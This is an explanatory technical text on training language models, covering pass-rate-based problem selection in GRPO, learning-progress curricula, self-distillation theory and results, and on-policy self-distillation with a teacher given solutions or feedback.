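In GRPO, p = ½ is less special than it looks from the variance. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the advantages so that their squares add up to eight in every mixed group of eight (one with both correct and incorrect rollouts), whether one rollout is correct or four are. The main effect of p is on how often a group is mixed, which is 99% of the time at 0.5 and 90% at 0.25 or 0.75. By this measure, avoiding values of p near 0 or 1 matters more than hitting ½ exactly.

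Groups without a reward signal can also do harm. Many versions of GRPO penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, even when every advantage in the group is zero. In *AdaCuRL*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that such groups then pull the model back towards the reference, which can undo some of what it has learnt. Their method drops the penalty for these groups.

*AdaCuRL* also uses rewards to decide when to add harder problems. It sorts the problems by the starting model's pass rate, divides them into K equal buckets and trains on the easiest bucket first. A competence score c starts at 0 and rises after each block of training by (average reward − 0.5) × max(1 − c, 0.5). Bucket k joins the earlier buckets in the training set once c reaches (k − 1)/K. With four buckets and an average reward of 0.8, the first block raises c from 0 to 0.3, which passes the 0.25 threshold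 for adding the second bucket.

### Estimating a pass rate that keeps changing

A problem's difficulty changes as the model learns, so a list of medium-difficulty problems chosen before training soon goes out of date. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run, sampling 32 answers per problem at each checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. The ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, but only 21% of the problems that began with pass rates from 0.375 to 0.625 were still in that range at the end.

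A pass rate from a few rollouts is also imprecise. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied lists of problems with a pass rate of at most 0.1. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the overlap between two lists (the number of problems on both, divided by the number on either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. Sampling noise caused most of the disagreement between training runs. With 32 rollouts, testing one checkpoint twice reproduced about 81% of that disagreement.

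This noise matters when a curriculum permanently discards problems. Chakma and colleagues re-examined hard problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable and found that the model improved on them about a third as fast as on problems labelled learnable. Of 218 problems that earned no reward throughout at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test of 128 attempts each.

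Pooling results from earlier visits reduces the noise without extra rollouts. *DRIFT* (2026) keeps a moving average of each problem's pass rate and gives less weight to correct rollouts on problems that are very easy or very hard. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep a probability distribution over each pass rate. It is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which act as counts of successes and failures and both start at 1. After s successes in k rollouts, they become

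a ← λa + (1 − λ) + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ) + k − s

A factor λ below 1 makes old results fade. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 rollouts and, on the next visit, in 6 of 8. After the first visit, a = 3 and b = 7, so the estimated pass rate is 0.30. With λ = 0.5, the second visit gives a = 8 and b = 6, so the estimate rises to 0.57. Without fading, it would be 0.50.

At each step, the method draws a random value from each candidate problem's distribution and trains on the problems whose values are closest to ½. The random draw gives problems with little history a chance of being selected. Qu and colleagues compared this with dynamic sampling, which generates rollouts for extra problems and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. On five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% with random selection, 51.8% with predicted difficulty and 52.0%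 with dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling used 2.9 million rollouts, while the other two used 0.74 million each. The gain over random selection is partly due to a weak baseline, because performance in the random run collapsed during training.

### How much selection by pass rate gains

Singh, Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test, reported in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). They fixed their hypotheses before each study, gave every method the same number of generated tokens and repeated the main comparisons with dozens of random seeds. Their filter draws 24 mathematics problems and predicts the pass rate of each from the model's representation of the question. The model then trains on the six problems with predicted pass rates closest to ½, plus two chosen at random.

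With the filter, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8, but the other four models showed no significant gain with the same pool of problems. At equal training time, the two gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used for evaluation, and choosing 8 of the 24 candidates at random didn't reproduce them. Dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, because the discarded rollouts used part of the token budget.

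At the standard learning rate, the filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them, so the usual argument for aiming at a pass rate of ½ doesn't explain these results. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy rose where the model was likely to fail on most of the candidate problems, because choosing problems near ½ then shifts training towards easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the outcome of five of six further tests. In the two most direct tests, aiming the filter at 0.25 instead of ½ lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points.

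The filter mainly speeds up learning early in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points before training was a fifth complete, then shrank to 0.8. On Qwen3-0.6B, in a run of twice the usual length, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5. Ordinary GRPO with double the learning rate matched the filter's accuracy on that model. Some reported gains from curricula may therefore come from comparing them with a baseline that learns too slowly.

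Li, Chen and Lu asked whether a model should stay with medium problems or move on to harder ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with eight rollouts per problem, using only problems in the current band. A staged curriculum moved from easier to harder bands whenever accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Accuracy |
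|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4 |
| Medium band throughout (3 to 5 of 8 correct) | 64.5 |
| Easy-to-hard order fixed before training | 65.2 |
| Staged, up to a harder band (2 to 4 of 8 correct) | 65.9 |
| The same, plus 100 updates on a still harder band (1 to 3 of 8) | 64.1 |

Staying with medium problems brought no real benefit. This fits the rule from Singh and colleagues, since the model already solved about two-thirds of the problems before training. Moving one band further helped, but moving two erased the gain. The pattern was the same with every seed, but the differences are small, since 1.5 points is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems. The final decline may come partly from longer training, because the curriculum left each band only after 100 updates without a clear improvement. The fixed order did nearly as well as the staged curriculum even though its difficulty estimates were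 out of date.

Filtering can matter more when the reward itself is unreliable. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on open-ended questions, with another language model grading the answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. They kept only the questions on which the starting model had a pass rate of 20% to 50%. Without this filter, the score on difficult requests in ArenaHard, a test of answer quality, fell from 76.5 to 69.7, which is below the 71.0 of the starting model. They also tried other bands, using a different judge for the evaluation, so these scores are comparable only with one another:

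| Pass-rate band | Training questions | ArenaHard, difficult requests | ArenaHard, creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

No band was best on every test, and the hardest one also had less than half as much data. Having a filter seems to matter more than its exact limits, as the flat middle of the GRPO calculation suggests. Part of the benefit probably comes from removing noisy questions, which were disproportionately common among those with very low pass rates.

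Problems with the same pass rate can differ in how much the model learns from them. *Where Groups Split* (2026) divided problems into three bands by initial pass rate, then split each band in half by a score meant to predict which problems would produce mixed groups. Among the hardest mathematics problems, training on the high-scoring half gave 40.1% accuracy, and training on the low-scoring half gave 32.8%. Some of this gap may come from errors in the measured pass rates, which the score could partly correct.

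### Learning progress and the noisy TV

Learning progress measures how quickly a model is improving, usually as the fall in loss on a task over a stretch of training, whereas loss and pass rate measure how well it does now. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using learning progress to encourage exploration by rewarding an agent when its predictions of its surroundings improved.

The simpler alternative is to reward prediction error, so that the agent looks for whatever it can't yet predict. However, some things always stay unpredictable. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to random channels. Every new picture was a surprise and so earned a reward, which greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the goal. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

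Three prediction tasks show the difference:

| Task | Loss before practice | Loss after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roll of a fair die | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| A pattern the model is learning | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A pattern it already knows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A curriculum based on prediction error would select the die, while one based on learning progress would select the pattern that the model is learning. Using reducible loss would also exclude the die, but it requires a reference model, whereas learning progress only requires comparing the model's current performance with its earlier performance.

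In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used learning progress to choose training tasks. After each batch, they measured how much the network had learnt and passed this as a reward to a bandit algorithm, which favours the tasks that have earned the most reward but keeps trying the others. In some cases this halved the time needed to reach satisfactory performance, but choosing tasks uniformly at random was still a surprisingly strong baseline. They suggested that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest already dominate the gradient, so uniform sampling produces an implicit curriculum.

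Progress measured on the training examples can be misleading. Between the fourth and fifth epochs, the mislabelled photograph's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.22, by far the largest drop of the three, because the network is memorising the wrong label. Measuring progress on fresh examples of the same task avoids this. Progress is negative on a task the model is forgetting. *Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) uses the size of the change regardless of its sign, so the model practises forgotten tasks again.

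A skill that the model is about to learn is harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a typical token plateaus before it drops. During the plateau, learning progress is close to zero, just as it is for the roll of a die. A curriculum based on progress therefore has to keep sampling tasks that show no progress, or it may exclude some shortly before the model can learn them.

Selecting problems with pass rates near ½ can run into a version of the noisy TV problem. If a faulty checker graded answers to a problem at random, the pass rate would stay at ½ and the filter would keep choosing that problem. Tracking whether the pass rate rises would eventually expose the fault, but it would require sampling the problem many times, because two estimates from eight rollouts each typically differ by about 0.25 by chance when the true pass rate is ½.

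## Why can a model improve by imitating itself?

A network trained to match the predictions of an identical network, called the teacher, sometimes does better than the teacher on new data, even without any new training examples. The main reason seems to be that the teacher's predictions contain less noise than the original labels. The benefit disappears if the teacher has fitted every label exactly, and repeated imitation eventually removes useful detail along with the noise. Language models can gain in a related way. Fine-tuning one model on its own unchecked programs raised its score on programming problems from 42.4% to 55.3%, though tests in other settings have found smaller or mixed effects.

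### Born-again networks

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known example of a model improving by imitating itself. The researchers first trained a network in the usual way. They then trained a second network of the same design, from new random starting weights, to match the first one's output probabilities. The second network often did better than the first on held-out data. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained in succession this way improved results further.

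The student can also learn from the original labels. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, write the loss with an imitation weight ξ:

loss = ξ × (loss against the teacher's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (loss against the label)

For a classifier, this means training on a blend of the two targets. Suppose a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", and the teacher gives it 0.72 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.02 for "rabbit". With ξ = 0.5, the blended target is 0.53 for "dog" and 0.36 for "cat". Once ξ exceeds about 0.6, "cat" has the larger share. The correction works only if the teacher hasn't memorised the wrong label.

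Even correct labels are noisy estimates of the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of photographs with a certain blurry shape show a cat and 30% show a fox. The target for "cat" is 1 or 0 on each photograph, with a variance of 0.21 around the true probability. A teacher that predicts 0.65 for all of them has a squared error of only 0.0025 relative to that probability. Fang and colleagues describe a 2021 result showing that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which isn't always the most accurate teacher.

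### Repeated fitting as a filter

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explain the gain as a form of regularisation, a preference for simple functions. They study regression, where a model predicts numbers, and training balances fitting the labels against a penalty on complicated functions.

Their analysis splits the labels of the training set into components. Each component has an eigenvalue d, which is large for broad patterns that a simple function can produce and small for patterns that need a complicated one. If y is the size of a component in the labels and f its size in the fitted function, training minimises

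(f − y)² + c·f²/d

where c is the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives f = y·d/(d + c). Self-distillation uses f as the next y, so if c stays fixed, every fit multiplies the component by the same factor again. With c = 1, these shares remain:

| Component | d | 1 fit | 2 fits | 3 fits | 10 fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern | 9 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.349 |
| Finer detail | 3 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.422 | 0.056 |
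| Mostly noise | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The noise shrinks fastest, then the detail, then the broad pattern. For example, suppose the true values are 5 for the broad pattern, 2 for the detail and 0 for each of ten noise components, and label noise adds an error of variance 1 to each of the twelve. If a fit keeps a share k of a component whose true value is a, the expected squared error for that component is (1 − k)²a² + k². The total over all twelve is 4.4 after ordinary training and 3.3 after one round of self-distillation. It rises to 4.0 after two rounds and 5.4 after three, because the error from losing real signal grows by more than the error from noise falls.

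A single fit with a stronger penalty has a different effect from repeated fits. Three fits at c = 1 cut a component with d = 1 to 0.125 and one with d = 9 to 0.729. A single fit at c = 7 also cuts the first to 0.125, but it cuts the second to 0.563. In the twelve-component example, the best penalty for a single fit (about 1.9) gives an error of 3.6, which is higher than the error after one round of self-distillation with c = 1.

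In the paper, c changes from round to round. Every fit is allowed the same mean squared error ε against its current targets, so c tends to rise as the targets shrink. Once the mean square of the targets falls below ε, the zero function meets the tolerance, and all information from the original labels is lost. The paper proves that at least (r − 1)/κ rounds pass before this happens, where r is the root mean square of the labels divided by √ε, and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With r = 100 and κ = 9, that is 11 rounds. If ε were zero, the first fit would reproduce the labels exactly, and so would every later one.

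Mobahi and colleagues then ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation with two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose at first and later fell, as the theory predicts, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Networks trained once and stopped at the same training loss as a self-distilled network performed differently on the test images.

### Other explanations

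Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, attribute the useful part of a teacher's predictions to stopping its training early. In a very wide network trained on squared error, each gradient step multiplies each component of the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the component's eigenvalue. If ηλ is 0.5 for a broad pattern and 0.05 for a noisy one, five steps leave 3% of the error on the broad pattern and 77% of the error on the noisy one. A teacher stopped at that point has learnt mostly the broad pattern. If it trained until it matched every label exactly, its predictions would give a student no information beyond the labels.

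In one experiment, researchers trained a large network on CIFAR-100 for between 40 and 200 epochs and used it to teach a smaller one. The teacher trained for 80 epochs produced the best student, although longer training didn't make the teacher overfit. This result is compatible with Mobahi and colleagues' finding that self-distillation differs from early stopping. A teacher is useful only if it hasn't fitted all the noise, and further rounds of distillation then filter its predictions again.

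Das and Sanghavi study how much weight to give the teacher when labels contain random errors. In linear regression, a higher ξ makes the student less sensitive to noise but pulls its estimates further from the truth on average. The best ξ therefore rises with the noise. It can exceed 1, which gives the label a negative weight and moves the student away from it. In the twelve-component example, the best ξ after one round of self-distillation also rises with the noise, from about 1.05 at a noise variance of 1 to 1.8 at a variance of 4. At a variance of 0.1 it is negative, so any imitation does harm.

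Das and Sanghavi also trained classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained networks. With 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, values of ξ above 1 worked better on several datasets than the usual range of 0 to 1. When the labels were clean, training on the teacher's outputs alone brought no gain.

Label noise alone probably doesn't explain the born-again results, because those networks also improved on standard benchmarks with mostly correct labels. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) suggest another mechanism. They assume that most images contain several features, or views, any of which is enough to identify the class. A car might be recognisable by its wheels, windows or headlights. Once a network can classify most cars by their wheels, further training teaches it little about headlights, and it memorises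 the few photographs in which the wheels are hidden. Its random starting weights determine which features it learns.

The teacher's probabilities reflect the features it has learned. For example, it might give a small probability of "cat" to cars whose headlights look like eyes. To match these probabilities, the student has to learn the teacher's features, and its own starting weights lead it to learn others as well, so it gets some of the benefit of averaging two networks. This account also fits Das and Sanghavi's result on clean labels, because a classifier on top of a fixed network can't learn new features.

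Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, return to linear regression and tune a separate imitation weight for every round, so each round adds one adjustable setting to the filter. With c = 1, one round at ξ = 2 removes every component with d = 1 and keeps 72% of one with d = 9. In favourable cases, many tuned rounds can reduce the avoidable error by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. On real regression datasets, the error fell by up to 47%. Mobahi and colleagues saw accuracy fall after many rounds because they used no original labels after the first fit and had no weights to tune. With ideal tuning, an extra round can't hurt, since some choice of weights reproduces the previous result. In practice, the weights have to be chosen on held-out data, and there may be too little of it to tune many weights reliably.

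The explanations overlap, but they differ in when they expect self-distillation to fail:

| Explanation | Main assumptions | No gain or harm expected when |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger regularisation | Squared error, fixed components | Rounds continue too long, or useful detail has small eigenvalues |
| Early stopping | Very wide network, noise learnt late | The teacher has fitted every label |
| Averaging out label noise | Linear or logistic model, random label errors | Labels are clean |
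| Several views | Redundant features, new starting weights | Each class has one useful feature, or the features are fixed |
| Tuned repeated rounds | Linear regression, well-chosen weights | There is too little held-out data to choose the weights |

### Simple self-distillation for code

A language model that writes programs has no noisy labels to filter if it trains only on its own output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, nevertheless found large gains. Their method has three steps:

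1. Sample one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems.
2. Remove only empty answers and single-line stubs, without running or checking any code.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss.

The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Version 6 has 131 problems and version 5 has 374.

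| Model | v6 before | v6 after | v5 before | v5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.7 |

The smallest gain on version 6, 2.1 points, amounts to fewer than three problems. The largest is about 17 problems, and most of it remains on the larger version 5.

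If training only made the model more confident in its most likely answers, its attempts would tend to become less varied. Here, the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%.

The method works only because the samples don't follow the model's ordinary distribution. Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct with a temperature of 1.6 and a top-p of 0.8. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-p then keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.8, and drops the rest. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens dropped, the model's target would be its own current prediction, so the expected gradient at the start of training would be zero.

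The paper distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as a variable name that the code has already fixed. At a "fork", several continuations could lead to a working solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. Applying the settings above to an invented example of each gives these training targets:

| Position | Model's probabilities | Training target |
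|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.96, then four tokens at 0.01 | 1 |
| Fork | 0.45, 0.30, 0.17, then four tokens at 0.02 | 0.431, 0.334, 0.235 |

At the lock, training removes the small chance of choosing a wrong token, which matters because a program contains many locks. If a program has 100 locks and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets them all right only 37% of the time. At the fork, training removes the unlikely tokens and makes the three leading options closer in probability.

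No single temperature lets the original model both protect the locks and keep variety at the forks. A low temperature reduces variety at the forks, and a high one leaves the locks unprotected. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a range of temperatures. Its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, so tuning the temperature recovers about one point of the 12.9-point gain from training on its own outputs.

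They also varied the sampling settings in shorter training runs. Without truncation (dropping unlikely tokens), the results depended mostly on the product of the training and test temperatures, and scores were highest when that product was near 1.2. The best run with truncation reached 49.7%, higher than any run without it.

One control sampled at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and many others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, so the gain can't depend mainly on the samples being correct programs.

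The theory also doesn't fully explain that result. According to the paper's formula, a model that perfectly fitted untruncated samples would behave like the original model at a different temperature, but no tested temperature took the original above 43.5%. The extra gain presumably comes from something the formula leaves out, such as the imperfect fit after limited training. Part of it may also be luck, since 48.1% was the best of many combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, although neighbouring combinations came within one or two points.

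### Results in other settings

Two later papers used simple self-distillation as a baseline for their own methods. Both changed the sampling or testing conditions, so neither is a direct replication.

*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and evaluated the model on six tests. The average score fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.3%. The two programming scores rose by 1.6 and 0.6 points, but accuracy at using software tools fell from 61.8% to 55.9%. At test time, the model always chose the most probable token, so it couldn't make errors by sampling unlikely tokens or explore where several continuations were plausible. Most of the proposed benefits therefore could not appear.

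Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tried the method on an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its own successful and failed attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. They sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, where the theory predicts that the expected gradient is zero at the start of training. The gain may be due to chance, because the standard error of a single run over 500 tasks is about 2.2 points. Training on a limited set of samples may also have made the model favour the actions in them, which would change its behaviour even though the expected gradient starts at zero.

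Training on programming alone can harm other skills. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME 2024, partly because it often wrote a program instead of giving a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on nearly every test.

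### What an unaided copy cannot supply

Self-distillation can help a model make better use of what it already knows, but it has no source of new facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points in each of the five Qwen and Llama models, even where programming scores improved by more than ten points.

It can also remove correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, because the method doesn't distinguish them from mistakes. If the right continuation at the fork above were one of the tokens with probability 0.02, its target would be zero, and training would make it even less likely.

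Smoothing also cannot correct an error that many examples share, such as the "dog" label on 400 of the 1,000 birds in the earlier example. Repeated fitting preserves a broad pattern like this better than fine detail. Dong and colleagues prove that their form of self-distillation recovers the true labels, assuming that the data form tight clusters with fewer than half of the labels wrong in each.

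New information has to come from outside the model, such as from the results of running code or from a teacher that has seen the solution. Light and colleagues had their agent write a short explanation of each attempt, then trained it only on the explanations. This raised its score to 49.2%, compared with 47.0% for imitating the attempts themselves. The score was the same when the agent wrote its explanations without the final test results. It could still see the results of its commands and its own tests, so even this version used evidence from outside the model.

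## What happens when the teacher is the same model with extra information?

A model usually solves more problems when its prompt includes a worked solution or an error message. On-policy self-distillation uses the model with this help as a teacher for the same model without it. The student learns quickly on narrow tasks, where the test questions resemble those in training. It often gets worse at competition mathematics, apparently because it copies the short, confident style of a teacher that already has the solution. Using self-distillation on several subjects in a row can also erase much more of the model's earlier ability than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

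### How the teacher scores an answer

Each training step has three parts:

1. The student receives a question x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the question and some extra information c, such as a demonstration, a correct solution or an error message. It writes nothing. At every position in the student's answer, it computes the probabilities of the next token, given what the student had written up to that point.
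3. A gradient step brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss adds up the KL divergences over all positions:

loss = Σ_t KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The gradient treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, because training could otherwise lower the loss by making the teacher ignore c.

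*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The student's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose the student gives "n + 1" a probability of 0.6 as the end of the range and "n" 0.4, while the teacher, with the feedback in its prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The log ratios, ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 and ln(0.9/0.4) = +0.81, take the place of the advantages in GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same advantage. This position adds 0.75 to the loss. Where the student and teacher agree, as they probably would on the word "return", the log ratio is zero.

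A model learns nothing from matching its own current predictions, so any gain depends on the extra information and on how well the model can use it.

### Learning from demonstrations and error messages

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert demonstration in the teacher's prompt, a method they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). When tested on choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with a matching one. The perfect score is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the right choice, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid.

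SDFT did better in two experiments than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce expert answers. In the first, the model learned about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its training data ended. SDFT answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. In the second, the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think learned from medical answers that contained no reasoning. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

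Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on science, tool use and medicine in turn. With SDFT, the model learnt each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on. SDFT takes about 2.5 times the compute and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it needs a capable model. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion.

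Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, needs no expert. The teacher's extra information is the student's own correct rollout for the same problem, the error messages from a failed attempt, or both. On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. When the types of feedback were compared, error messages alone gave 39.9%, correct rollouts alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the combined score to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards what the student had already written.

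After five hours of training, SDPO scored higher than GRPO in seven of ten comparisons on science questions and tool use. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO, compared with 57.5% for the better of two GRPO versions. SDPO also seemed to cause slightly less forgetting. After the programming training, average accuracy on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO.

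### Surer answers and worse mathematics

SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues took as a sign of more efficient reasoning. In mathematics, however, shorter answers can come with lower accuracy, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help with 100 problems that it could solve in one to four of eight attempts. They also counted ten words that tend to express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps":

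| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The more useful the information, the shorter and surer the answers. This is reasonable for a model that has the solution, but a student without it may still need to check its work. To see whether the style itself does harm, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written without help, or on 800 that it had written with the full solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

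| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 unguided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

All 1,600 answers were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the damage. But the guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of less doubt from the effect of less reasoning.

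On-policy training produced the same pattern. SDPO with full solutions cut the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Leaving the reasoning out of the solutions made the drop smaller, but the model still finished below its starting accuracy. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's in these runs, but lowering it to GRPO's level only delayed the decline.

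The teacher's scores affect words of doubt especially strongly. The divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 per token but reached 0.516 on "Hmm". Training changed more than the student's wording, since its average entropy per token also fell from 0.378 to 0.248.

Kim and colleagues then suppressed expressions of doubt without a teacher. They trained the model with GRPO but set the advantage of every word on their list to −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO. This is fairly strong evidence that discouraging these words can do harm. The test is imperfect because the penalty also applies to words such as "check" and "likely" where they express no doubt.

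### Why chemistry gains where mathematics loses

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. The programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with some test cases held back. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests come from other sources. A model doesn't need doubt to follow a known procedure on a familiar type of question, but on an unfamiliar type, doubt gives it a chance to notice that an approach is failing.

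They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. But on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, SDPO hurt performance most when it had the fewest training problems. SDPO therefore looks good after narrow training only if the test is equally narrow. Training on some of the six types of chemistry question and testing on the others would show whether the chemistry gains have the same limit.

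### Thinking models lose the benefit of longer answers

Thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five did worse on average across three mathematics competitions, with up to 38,912 tokens allowed per answer:

| Model | Before | After |
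|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

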